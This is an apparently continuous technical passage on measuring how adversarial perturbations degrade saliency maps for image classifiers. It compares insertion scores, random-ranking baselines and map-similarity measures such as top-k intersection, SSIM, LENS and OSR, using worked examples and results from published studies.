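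A map's resistance to random noise is a poor guide to how far its insertion score drops under attack. Joo and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each image's map and the maps of randomly perturbed copies. For the ordinary ResNet-18 on ImageNet100, this was 0.948 for LRP and 0.790 for the plain gradient, so the LRP maps looked much steadier. But under attack, the LRP score fell by 14.8 points, from 50.1 to 35.3, while the plain gradient's score fell by 10.0. The LRP map still had the higher score after the attack.

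Several details limit what these figures can show. All 14 networks, including the ordinary ones, use softplus with $\beta = 3$ in place of ReLU, so even the undefended networks are smoother than a standard classifier and may give smaller drops. The budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 are also well below the 8/255 that Ghorbani and colleagues used for their main examples. Joo and colleagues searched over training settings and published scores for the ones that gave the most resistance to noise. They report no margins of error with these scores, so gaps of a few tenths of a point may not reflect real differences.

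More important, the attack is optimized to make the map look like a frame, not to lower the insertion score. Another perturbation within the same budget might displace the important pixels more thoroughly, so the lowest possible score may be well below the reported one. The score also depends on the choice of target. A target with a bright spot in the middle of the picture would often move importance onto the object and might raise the score.

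### Why two scores still need a random ranking

Calling either score high or low requires the reference mentioned earlier, the score of a random ranking. In the four-patch example, this depends on the confidence for every possible set of patches. Let the sets that the table leaves out have these values:

- C alone gives 0.13.
- AC, AD, BC and BD give 0.62, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.48.
- ABD and ACD give 0.84 and 0.66.

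The average confidence is 0.35 over all sets of one patch, 0.53 over all sets of two, and 0.70 over all sets of three. The average score over all 24 possible rankings is 0.52.

A map with no information about which patches matter would score about 0.52, which is chance level. The original map beats chance by 0.17, and the map with A and B swapped still beats it by 0.15. The reversed map scores 0.3175, a drop of 0.37 from the original. This is well below chance because the reversed map tends to rank the important patches low.

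One can express the result as the share of the map's advantage over chance that survives the attack:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Ins}(x',x) - r}{\mathrm{Ins}(x,x) - r}$$

where $r$ is the random score. It is 0.93 for the swap and −1.22 for the reversal. The ratio is useless when the original map barely beats chance, because the denominator is then close to zero.

A random ranking of pixels often gets an insertion score not far below that of a real saliency map. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) compared the plain gradient with a random ranking on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The gradient scored 0.363 against 0.233 on ResNet50V2, 0.303 against 0.166 on VGG16, 0.229 against 0.115 on EfficientNet and 0.253 against 0.138 on MobileNetV2, a lead of 0.11 to 0.14 (11 to 14 points). Joo and colleagues report no random ranking, but if the plain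 gradient had a similar lead in their experiments, the 10.0-point drop on ImageNet100 would have removed most of it.

The random score has to come from the same setup as the scores it is compared with. Yang and colleagues' 0.219 for the plain gradient on ResNet50V2 is below the 0.233 given above for a random ranking, but the two studies ran the metric differently, so this doesn't show that the plain gradient is worse than chance. *EvalAttAI* (2023) handles this well by putting random noise through the same procedure in place of a saliency map and judging each method by how far its curve rises above the noise curve.

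Real methods sometimes fail this comparison. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, a 2021 study of programs that play video games, random maps outscored every saliency method on Frostbite and Space Invaders. Testing whether an attack lowers a map's score is of little use if the map already scores below a random one.

The result is easiest to interpret when the non-adversarial score is well above chance and the adversarial score is near or below it. In that case, the map gave the user information about the classifier, and an imperceptible change removed that information. The ordinary ResNet-18 on ImageNet100 may be an example, but the control needed to confirm this is missing.

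If both scores are well above chance, the important pixels stayed near the top of the map's ranking. The map may still have changed a lot, as in the swap of A and B, and a stronger attack might have done more harm. Two high scores also don't show that the map describes how the network reaches its decision. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion score shows only that the retained pixels are sufficient along one path from the base image to the original. The metric places no constraint on the network's hidden computation.

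When both scores are low, the drop between them is small and can be mistaken for robustness. For example, a method that ignores the image and always ranks the top left corner first would have a drop of exactly zero, because no attack can change its map, but its map would give no information about the classifier. Joo and colleagues saw a similar problem when they gave the angle penalty too much weight. Some maps "broke" and highlighted edges whatever the input was. These maps were extremely stable under random noise, but their insertion scores were low both with and without the attack. If the study had reported only stability, these networks would have ranked among the best.

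A fixed map that always ranks pixels from the centre outwards would probably also beat a random ranking on many photographs, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. It would have a respectable non-adversarial score and an identical adversarial one. It is therefore a stricter control than a random ranking, and no harder to compute.

An attacked map can score higher than the original. Such a result would be evidence about the original map more than about the attack, because a ranking that an unrelated change can improve wasn't a good one. In Joo and colleagues' results, attacked maps never score higher on average, though they may for individual images.

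Ghorbani and colleagues used random noise as a control. The equivalent here is $\mathrm{Ins}(x + \eta, x)$, where $\eta$ is random noise of the same size as the attack. If this score is as low as the adversarial one, random noise alone is enough to produce a score that low.

### RelEx: masking the attacked image

Lim, Lee and Kim (2021) ran a related test in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* while evaluating RelEx, their saliency method. RelEx treats the map as a mask with values between 0 and 1 and optimises it for each image. The mask has to keep the classifier's confidence in a chosen class high when multiplied with the image and with 100 noisy copies of it. A penalty keeps the mask small, and a further term discourages the part of the image outside the mask from supporting the class.

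Their test multiplies the attacked image by a saliency map and checks whether the classifier assigns the result to the original class. The retrieval rate is the proportion of images for which it does. The map comes from either the attacked image or the original, corresponding to $\mathrm{Ins}(x', x')$ and $\mathrm{Ins}(x, x')$ respectively. Both versions take their pixels from the attacked image, so neither corresponds to $\mathrm{Ins}(x', x)$. Unlike insertion, the test uses the map's values and not just its ranking, and it evaluates a single masked image instead of a whole curve.

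#### Attacks that change the class

Most of the evidence comes from prediction attacks. Lim and colleagues attacked 4,000 ImageNet photographs on an ordinary ResNet-50 and another 1,000 on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose training included worst-case perturbed images. They used projected gradient descent, the repeated steps and clipping described earlier, to try to make the classifier choose any wrong class.

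On the ordinary network, RelEx maps of the attacked images retrieved the original class at every attack budget. The other methods' retrieval rates fell sharply even at the smallest budget. RelEx maps of the original images also retrieved the original class when applied to the attacked images, up to a budget of 1.0.

The network takes rescaled values between −2.117 and 2.639, so the smallest budget, 0.07, is about 1.5 per cent of the range, or roughly 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A budget of 1.0 is about a fifth of the range. The largest, 8, is wider than the range, so it doesn't constrain the attack.

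The larger perturbations may also not have been very adversarial. Lim and colleagues list 40 steps of size 0.01, which can move a value by at most 0.4. These steps alone would give an L2 norm of at most 155, but the reported average for a budget of 1.0 is 215. A random starting point drawn uniformly from within that budget would have a norm of about 224, so the perturbation is probably mostly random noise. RelEx optimises its masks on noisy copies, which would help it against such noise.

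Lim and colleagues also scored how relevant the highlighted pixels were. They used the deletion score $D$ and a preservation score $P$, from removing the least salient pixels first. Since deletion with the ranking reversed is equivalent to insertion, preservation is an insertion score in all but name, except that they appear to start from the masked image instead of the full one. They combine the two into

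$$R = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{1-D}}$$

which is high only if both scores are good. The table gives part of their results. The column for unattacked images is calculated from the average deletion and preservation scores that they publish separately, so it is approximate.

| Method | Ordinary network, no attack | Ordinary, budget 0.07 | Ordinary, budget 1.0 | Adversarially trained, budget 0.07 | Adversarially trained, budget 1.0 |
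|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| RelEx | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

RelEx has a far higher adversarial insertion score than the other methods, but their low scores are mostly to be expected. After a successful prediction attack, the classifier has almost no confidence in the original class, even when given the whole image. In one of Lim and colleagues' examples, its confidence falls from 0.997 to less than one in a billion. Even a map that ranks the pixels of that image perfectly can therefore score low, because inserting them does not restore the classifier's confidence.

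RelEx's relevance score oddly rises from 0.57 without an attack to 0.94 with one. An attack shouldn't make a map more relevant, so either the two experiments used different procedures or the score reflects something other than relevance. On unattacked images, RelEx's preservation score is lower than Grad-CAM's (0.409 versus 0.565), although Lim and colleagues claim the best results on both measures.

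A likely explanation is that the mask creates evidence as well as selecting it. RelEx directly maximises the confidence that the test measures, using the original class, which the classifier no longer predicts after the attack. In another example, the classifier's confidence is only 0.303 on the complete, unattacked image but 0.999 on the masked one. Lim and colleagues also took 400 CIFAR-10 images from a single class and used RelEx to generate an explanation for each of the ten classes. The masked images scored close to 1 for all ten. The researchers took this to mean that RelEx can extract the evidence for any class as long as the image contains some. It seems at least as plausible that a mask with a free value at every pixel can push the classifier towards any class, much as a prediction attack does. If so, the retrieval rate doesn't show that the map identifies what the classifier was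 using.

#### Attacks that keep the class

Lim and colleagues also ran explanation attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50, using 1,000 images. They used the method of Dombrowski and colleagues to impose another map, and the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues to scatter the original one. RelEx retrieved the class almost every time, Grad-CAM about 83 per cent of the time, and RT-Sal, another method that learns masks, about 60 per cent.

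When Lim and colleagues tried to attack RelEx itself, they obtained no adversarial images, so they tested it on images made to fool the other methods and assumed that the attacks would transfer. They suggest that the perturbations were too small to mislead RelEx, but leave a proper analysis for later work. The attacks may also have had no useful gradient to follow, since RelEx computes its map through a long optimisation. Because the other methods were attacked directly and RelEx was not, the comparison can't establish that RelEx resists an explanation attack designed for it.

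Retrieval is also much easier here because the classifier still recognises the original class in the complete image. A mask of all ones would succeed every time, even though it explains nothing. This may partly explain why Grad-CAM, with its broad and blurry maps, does well. The perturbations that imposed another map had an average L2 norm of about 628, close to the 680 of a prediction attack with a budget of 4, so many of these images must have looked different from the originals.

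#### Similar maps, different retrieval rates

To find out why RelEx did so well, Lim and colleagues compared the maps before and after each attack. By rank correlation, RelEx maps were about as similar to their originals as those of the other methods, although the researchers had expected them to change less. Under the prediction attacks, a version of RelEx that optimised its mask without the noisy copies produced maps less similar to their originals than every competitor's did. The overlap of the top 1,000 pixels showed the same pattern. How similar a map stayed to its original therefore did not predict how often the attacked map would retrieve the class.

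This isn't very surprising for the prediction attacks. The classifier's decision has changed, and a map that stays the same may not show why, which is why Nielsen and colleagues want maps to change when the decision does. Lim and colleagues found that maps from several existing methods stayed much the same while the retrieval rate collapsed.

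## How does insertion differ from comparing two saliency maps directly?

A direct comparison measures how much the saliency map has changed, while the insertion score measures whether the pixels it now ranks highest still restore the classifier's confidence. A map can remain useful after a large change or become much less useful after a small one. Ghorbani and colleagues compared maps directly, as have many later studies of attacks and defences, even though similarity between maps did not predict the retrieval rate in the RelEx experiments.

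### Four ways to compare two maps

Write $\phi$ for the map of the original image and $\phi'$ for the map of the attacked one.

**Top-k intersection.** If $S_k$ and $T_k$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels in the two maps, the score is

$$\frac{|S_k \cap T_k|}{k}$$

Top-$k$ intersection changes only when pixels cross the boundary of the top $k$. With $k = 1{,}000$, a pixel that slips from 1,000th to 1,001st place lowers the score as much as one that falls to last place.

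**Spearman rank correlation.** Let $R_i$ and $R'_i$ be the ranks of pixel $i$ in the two maps. Without ties,

$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (R_i - R'_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is here the number of pixels. The result is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. All pixels count equally, so the order of thousands of unimportant ones can dominate the result. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Spearman's coefficient for overall trends and a relative, Kendall's $\tau$, for individual rankings, because $\tau$ is more sensitive to local swaps. For a sense of scale, Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explanation methods in which the median Spearman correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

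**Structural similarity (SSIM).** This measure compares the maps as pictures, one small window at a time:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + c_1)(2\sigma_{\phi\phi'} + c_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1)(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the mean scores in the window, $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$ are the variances, $\sigma_{\phi\phi'}$ is the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. SSIM responds to changes in brightness, contrast and local pattern.

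**Cosine distance.** This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the maps:

$$1 - \frac{\phi\cdot\phi'}{\|\phi\|\,\|\phi'\|}$$

It ignores overall brightness, and the largest scores have the most influence on it.

The table applies all four to an invented map of six pixels in a row, with scores 0, 1, 8, 6, 3 and 2. For SSIM, the whole row is one window and the constants are zero.

| Change to the map | New scores | Top-2 intersection | Spearman | SSIM | Cosine distance |
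|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double every score | 0, 2, 16, 12, 6, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Square every score | 0, 1, 64, 36, 9, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Shift one pixel to the right | 2, 0, 1, 8, 6, 3 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Reorder the four lowest pixels | 3, 2, 8, 6, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.09 |

Squaring the scores nearly destroys the structural similarity but doesn't change their ranking, so it can't affect the insertion score. The maps alone don't determine how the last two changes affect insertion, because that depends on how the classifier responds to the pixels.

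### Maximum sensitivity

The measures above compare one pair of maps. Maximum sensitivity covers a whole neighbourhood of the image. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the largest change in the map within a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|\delta\|\le r} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|$$

A closely related quantity, the local Lipschitz estimate, divides each change by the size of the perturbation that caused it:

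$$L = \sup_{0<\|\delta\|\le r} \frac{\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}, \qquad \mathrm{SENS}_{\max} \le L\,r$$

In the earlier two-pixel illustration, the first component of the gradient is $10\cos(1000x_1)$. Starting from $x_1 = 0$ with $r = 0.01$, the gradient can change by at most 20, but $L$ is about 7,250, so the bound $Lr$ is about 72. The Lipschitz estimate depends on how steeply the gradient changes, so it can be large even when the total change is limited.

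Yeh and colleagues estimate maximum sensitivity by sampling random perturbations. This needs no second derivatives, but random samples can easily miss the worst perturbation of an image with 150,528 values. In *SAFARI*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) search for the worst case with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the most damaging perturbations. They also estimate the proportion of nearby images that keep the same predicted class but have an inconsistent map. They mention a rule of thumb that two maps are inconsistent if their Pearson correlation is below 0.4.

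Sensitivity has an awkward optimum. As Yeh and colleagues point out, the least sensitive map possible is a constant one, which explains nothing. They therefore pair sensitivity with infidelity, which compares the change a map predicts with the change that the classifier actually makes:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

where $I$ is a random, deliberately large perturbation. Infidelity and insertion both run the classifier on altered images, which none of the direct comparisons do.

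### Two dogs and an eye ring

Suppose each dog in the earlier photograph covers a tenth of the image, and either dog is enough for the classifier. The original map ranks the left dog first, then the right dog, then the background. An attack swaps the two dogs in the ranking and changes nothing else. The classifier's confidence is 0.05 for the base image, 0.85 with the left dog alone, 0.83 with the right dog alone, 0.92 with both and 0.95 for the whole photograph.

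The insertion score falls only from 0.882 to 0.880. The top 10 per cent of the two rankings have no pixels in common, so the top-k intersection at that level is zero, the lowest possible score. Someone using the map to find out which dog the classifier relied on would get a different answer after the attack. But the attacked map still highlights sufficient evidence for the classification, and the original was arguably misleading because it favoured one dog so strongly.

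The reverse case can arise with two species of bird that differ only in a ring around the eye. The ring occupies 50 of the 50,176 pixels, and the original map ranks them among its top 1,000. An attack moves those 50 pixels to the bottom of the ranking, but the top-1,000 intersection is still 0.95. Suppose the confidence starts at 0.10, and restoring the top 2 per cent of pixels raises it to 0.90 with the ring but only to 0.45 without it. If the confidence then stays level in both cases until the attacked ordering restores the ring at the end, the insertion score falls from about 0.89 to 0.45.

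The Spearman correlation is 0.99 in both examples because most of the 50,176 pixels kept roughly their old rank. It therefore doesn't distinguish an attack that did no harm from one that halved the score.

### When a shift of one pixel counts as damage

The top pixels in a gradient map are often scattered in fine lines and dots. If they form a vertical line one pixel wide, moving the line sideways by one pixel reduces the top-k intersection to zero, although a person would see the same line. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that top-k intersection over-penalises such shifts and so makes random noise look like a strong attack.

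Their correction, LENS (for "locality-sensitive"), accepts near misses. Let $N_w(T_k)$ contain every pixel in a square window of $2w+1$ pixels a side around each of the attacked map's top pixels. The precision version of the score is

$$\frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k}$$

or the share of the original top pixels that have an attacked top pixel nearby. A recall version exchanges the roles of the two maps. With $w = 0$, both reduce to the ordinary top-k intersection. The table gives average scores for integrated gradients on ordinarily trained networks. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing, and Flower a collection of flower photographs.

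| Images and window | Perturbation | Top-k intersection | LENS precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 7 × 7 | Top-k attack | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| | Mass-centre attack | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| | Random signs | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Flower, 5 × 5 | Top-k attack | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| | Mass-centre attack | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| | Random signs | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 × 3 | Top-k attack | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| | Mass-centre attack | 0.56 | 0.94 |
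| | Random signs | 0.54 | 0.95 |

On Fashion-MNIST, top-k intersection makes random noise look slightly more damaging than the mass-centre attack. On ImageNet, it counts 69 per cent of the top pixels as lost under noise, though most of them have moved by at most a few pixels. The two attacks still do serious damage on ImageNet after allowing for such small shifts. The problem varies with the dataset, since noise looks fairly harmless on Flower by either measure.

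A wider window can only raise the score, as Kamath and colleagues prove, so a high LENS value needs a reference level. If the top pixels of two unrelated maps were scattered at random, the expected precision would be roughly

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)^{(2w+1)^2}$$

With the settings in the table, this is about 0.62 for ImageNet, 0.79 for Flower and 0.71 for Fashion-MNIST, so the scores of 0.94 and 0.95 on Fashion-MNIST are less impressive than they look. The top pixels in real maps tend to cluster, so the windows overlap and cover less of the image. This is how the ImageNet attacks can score below 0.62. The remedy is to compute LENS between maps of different photographs and report the result as the chance level.

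Kamath and colleagues also propose selecting top pixels that are not close neighbours, so that they cover several parts of an object. Combined with the window, this makes nearly everything look robust. On Flower, recall is 0.95 for the top-k attack, 0.94 for the mass-centre attack and 0.97 for random noise. Spread-out pixels with wide windows cover most of a small image, so these scores are little help in telling one perturbation from another.

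To further support LENS, they showed people pairs of maps for flower images, one from the original and one from a perturbed copy, in random order. They classed 70 per cent of the responses as agreeing with LENS and 30 per cent as agreeing with top-k intersection. But the LENS category included people who preferred the perturbed map and people who found both maps relevant but dissimilar, so the survey only weakly supports the LENS formula.

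The insertion score tolerates small shifts without needing a window. If a map moves by a pixel or two within the same object, the restored content is usually similar, so the score hardly changes unless the classifier is sensitive to the difference.

### Similar to the eye or similar to the model?

Direct comparison also depends on which images count as similar. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that two images can look alike to a person while the model responds to them differently. If the output has changed, a changed map may be a correct explanation, and counting it as an error means attributing the network's instability to the explanation method. In their example, uniform noise of at most 0.05 per value changed the predicted class for about half the noisy copies of an image, and noise of 0.06 did so for 85 per cent.

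They therefore add a condition on the logit $f_c$ of the predicted class. An image $\tilde{x}$ is similar to $x$ if it belongs to

$$S = \{\tilde{x} : |f_c(x) - f_c(\tilde{x})| \le \Delta,\ \|\tilde{x}-x\|_2 \le r\}$$

and output-similarity-based robustness is the average distance between the maps:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim S}\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x})\|_2$$

Lower values are better. A separate generative adversarial network, trained for each photograph, produces similar images. One part generates images and another tries to distinguish them from about 1,500 copies of the photograph, while extra terms in the loss control the class and the logit.

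Kiourti and colleagues tested OSR on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with a well-trained and a badly trained classifier for each. On CIFAR-10, their accuracies were 83.9 and 56.9 per cent. Ordinary sensitivity, which compares an image with nearby training images, ranked the explanation methods differently for the two classifiers. Integrated gradients came last on the good CIFAR-10 model and fourth on the bad one. OSR gave the same ranking for both classifiers. Kiourti and colleagues take this as evidence that OSR measures the explanation method and not the quality of the network.

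The objection is sound, but the experiment gives the measure weaker support. OSR uses raw distances, so dividing every score in a map by ten would make the method look ten times as robust, and a difference in scale alone could rank the methods in the same order every time. The limit on the logit change is also loose. It is 5 for the images shown, and if the other logits stay fixed, a fall of 5 reduces a confidence of 99 per cent to about 40. The printed loss function also seems to work against the definition, since its logit term vanishes once the logit has *fallen* by the limit or more.

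The objection doesn't justify saliency maps in general either, since Dombrowski and colleagues imposed a map of their choice while holding the whole output almost constant. Relative output stability, which Bhusal and colleagues use alongside SSIM, is a simpler way to take the output into account. It relates the change in the map to the change in the logits.

Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity, the correlation between the summed scores of a set of pixels and how much removing those pixels changes the output. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients and input times gradient had low robustness and higher fidelity. Reporting robustness alone would have favored SmoothGrad without showing that its maps reflected the classifier least by this measure.

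### A comparison on medical images

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, compared ten explanation methods on skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They ran eight methods on four convolutional networks and two on four vision transformers. They tested three natural perturbations (reduced contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise) and one adversarial perturbation, a top-k attack with an L-infinity budget of 2/255 and 100 steps. They applied the attack to 100 images per method.

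They measured L2 distance, SSIM and a new "convolution density agreement". To compute the agreement score, they average each map over 3 × 3 windows, rescale it to sum to one, and subtract the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a distance between probability distributions) between the two maps from 1. Like LENS, the score allows for small shifts. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on the skin photographs; higher is better.

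| Method | Attack: agreement | Attack: SSIM | Low contrast: agreement | Low contrast: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Plain gradient | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

In their main ranking for convolutional networks, SmoothGrad comes first under attack. Under natural noise, Grad-CAM++ leads on agreement and SSIM, while SmoothGrad generally does better on L2 distance. For transformers, AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for attention layers, is the most robust under attack. Under natural noise, AttnLRP leads on SSIM and L2 distance, while LibraGrad, which modifies the backward pass, generally leads on agreement.

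How robust the plain gradient appears depends heavily on the measure. It is nearly level with SmoothGrad on agreement under attack but far behind on SSIM. This helps explain why Repetto and colleagues list it among the four strongest methods in one place and call it consistently vulnerable in another.

SmoothGrad's scores are almost the same under the attack as under reduced contrast. One possible reason is that SmoothGrad adds random noise, so two maps of the same unaltered image would also differ. Running it twice on each clean image would show how much this noise alone lowers the scores below 1. The attack may also have been weak, since the published algorithm differentiates the maps without replacing ReLU with softplus, which is sometimes necessary for ReLU networks.

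JPEG compression also cut the ResNet-50's accuracy on the skin photographs from 91 to 77 per cent. Some maps may therefore have changed because the prediction did, the confusion that Kiourti and colleagues warn about. The protocol doesn't include insertion, so it ranks maps by how well they keep their appearance, not by whether they still identify the pixels that the classifier needs.

### What to report side by side

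A study of explanation attacks should report the non-adversarial and adversarial insertion scores and at least one direct comparison of the maps that tolerates small shifts. It should also report a reference level for each measurement, using the score of a random ranking for insertion and the similarity between maps of unrelated images for the direct comparison. The random-noise control should cover both measurements. If the saliency method involves randomness, the study should add a second run on the clean image.

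The same table should include the change in the classifier's confidence, so that readers can see whether it could explain the change in the map. It should also list the attack's settings.

Averages can hide the most important cases, so the study should also plot the drop in insertion score against map similarity, with one point per image. The two-dogs photograph would show low top-k similarity and almost no drop. The bird would show high similarity and a large drop, so a reader who saw only the similarity scores would overlook it.

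## When does the insertion score mislead?

The insertion score misleads when something other than the pixel ranking changes it. The same map gets a lower score from a classifier that is less confident overall. Partly restored images are unlike anything in the training data, and the base image favours some saliency methods over others. Even without these effects, the score measures only one property of a map, and other reasonable tests can give conflicting results. Each problem can also distort the drop from the non-adversarial score to the adversarial score.

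### Less confident classifiers score lower

*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* compares 12 ImageNet classifiers. These include an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of five architectures, plus two ResNet-50s that were trained on a mix of normal and perturbed images. The researchers applied nine saliency methods to 2,000 photographs per architecture that both versions classified correctly. To compute the insertion score, they started with an image of zeros and restored 448 pixels at a time.

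In all five pairs, the ordinary network had the better insertion score and the adversarially trained one had the better deletion score. The researchers suspected that both metrics tracked the networks' confidence, which adversarial training lowers. The rank correlation between confidence and deletion score was 0.88 across network averages and 0.78 across single images. The researchers report no such correlation for insertion, but their published averages for the 12 networks give one of about 0.95.

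The table lists the ordinary network first in each pair and the adversarially trained one second. The insertion scores are averages over eight methods, because the ninth doesn't work on every architecture. The last column is a rough form of normalised insertion, calculated from the other two columns.

| Architecture | Average confidence | Insertion score | Insertion score ÷ confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
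| AlexNet | 0.79 / 0.41 | 0.582 / 0.333 | 0.74 / 0.81 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.78 / 0.49 | 0.632 / 0.428 | 0.81 / 0.87 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.89 / 0.56 | 0.727 / 0.496 | 0.82 / 0.89 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.90 / 0.66 | 0.780 / 0.579 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.87 / 0.41 | 0.611 / 0.338 | 0.70 / 0.82 |

Dividing the insertion score by the model's confidence reverses the result in every pair. So whether adversarial training seems to make saliency maps better or worse depends on this normalization, which many papers mention only in a footnote.

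Confidence affects the score even when the network stays the same. The ordinary ResNet-50's plain gradient maps scored 0.585 on the correctly classified photographs but 0.397 on 2,000 photographs drawn regardless of whether they were classified correctly. But confidence doesn't explain all the differences in score. The two ResNet-50s with mixed training were about as confident as the ordinary one (0.90 and 0.91 against 0.89) and still scored clearly higher on insertion, at 0.796 and 0.778 against 0.727.

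As mentioned earlier, the researchers advise against comparing models whose confidence differs. This advice applies to both metrics and rules out many of the comparisons one would want to make between a defended and an undefended network. Could some adjustment make these comparisons valid?

If we halve the logits of the two-class, four-patch classifier from earlier, it still predicts the same class for every image. Its plain gradient map also ranks the pixels in the same order, because every logit gradient is halved. Only its confidence changes, falling from 0.90 to 0.75 on the full image. The table gives the scores for the original ranking and for the attack that reversed it.

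| Quantity | Original logits | Halved logits |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adversarial score | 0.688 | 0.605 |
| Adversarial score | 0.318 | 0.394 |
| Drop | 0.370 | 0.211 |
| Non-adversarial score ÷ full-image confidence | 0.764 | 0.807 |
| Drop ÷ full-image confidence | 0.411 | 0.281 |
| Score of a random ranking | 0.521 | 0.509 |
| Share of the advantage over random that survives | −1.22 | −1.20 |

Normalisation doesn't solve the problem, because dividing by the final confidence corrects the end of the curve but overcorrects the rest. As in the five real pairs, the less confident classifier scores lower before normalisation and higher after it. Measuring the drop between two scores from the same network doesn't solve it either. Halving the logits shrinks the drop by more than 40 per cent, although the map and the attack are the same. Someone who saw only the drops would conclude that the map had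 become more robust.

The share of the map's advantage over a random ranking that remains after the attack hardly changes. Multiplying every confidence by one constant and adding another doesn't change this ratio, and halving the logits has roughly that effect here. This is only one invented example, but the ratio is the only adjustment in the table that would have prevented the wrong conclusion. Another option is to rescale one network's logits so that both networks have the same average confidence before computing the scores.

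Real networks differ in more than the scale of their logits, and the published scores suggest how much this could affect the drop. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the nine methods scored between 0.585 (plain gradient) and 0.819 (RISE). On the adversarially trained one, they scored between 0.466 and 0.536. An attack that turned the best of these pixel rankings into the worst would therefore lower the score by 23 points on the first network and 7 on the second. Even after dividing by each network's average confidence, the drops would be 0.26 and 0.125. A small drop on an adversarially trained network may partly mean that its score depends little on the ranking.

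### Half-restored images are unlike the training data

A classifier learns from whole photographs, but the insertion test uses images with only a few thousand pixels scattered over a black or blurred background. The classifier's confidence in such an image may depend as much on how it handles unfamiliar inputs as on which pixels are visible.

Picard and colleagues measured how far an image lies from the training data by its distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal features. They found that about 80 per cent of the insertion score accumulates while the image is still far from the training data. Most of the deletion score comes from images close to the training data.

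Deletion is also less reliable than it looks. With a good map, confidence collapses after the first few deletions, so nearly all the area under the curve comes from the first few images, which are almost complete. But the curve would look the same if confidence had collapsed because the blacked-out regions had disrupted the network's prediction. Insertion is more worrying, because a high score depends on the network being confident about images unlike those it was trained on.

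*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) found that confidence often fell during insertion, which would not happen if restoring pixels only added evidence. Confidence rose or stayed level in only 67 per cent of steps with a black base image and 65 per cent with a blurred one. Some falls are legitimate, because restored pixels can support another class, but this seems unlikely to explain falls in about a third of all steps.

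They also scored two maps that ought to do badly, one made of random values and one produced by the Canny edge detector, a standard algorithm that finds outlines without using the classifier. On insertion with a black base image, the edge detector averaged 0.401, better than the plain gradient's 0.371. On deletion, where lower is better, the random map (0.302) beat Grad-CAM (0.310).

#### Undoing a tiny perturbation instead of restoring pixels

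Their alternative keeps every image close to a natural photograph. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss $L$ for the class, and change every pixel value by one step on the scale from 0 to 255 in the direction that raises the loss: $\delta_i = \frac{1}{255}\,\mathrm{sign}(\partial L/\partial x_i)$.
2. Skip the image if this doesn't change the predicted class.
3. Undo the perturbation pixel by pixel, starting with the highest-ranked pixels in the saliency map.
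4. Record the classifier's confidence along the way and take the area under the curve. A higher score is better.

The perturbed image replaces the base image. Its pixel values differ from the original's by no more than a slight change in brightness would cause, but the classifier no longer recognises the class. The fast gradient sign method creates the perturbation in a single gradient step. Repeating the step with projected gradient descent raised the attack success rate (from 95.8 to 100 per cent on chest X-rays) but didn't change the ranking of the saliency methods.

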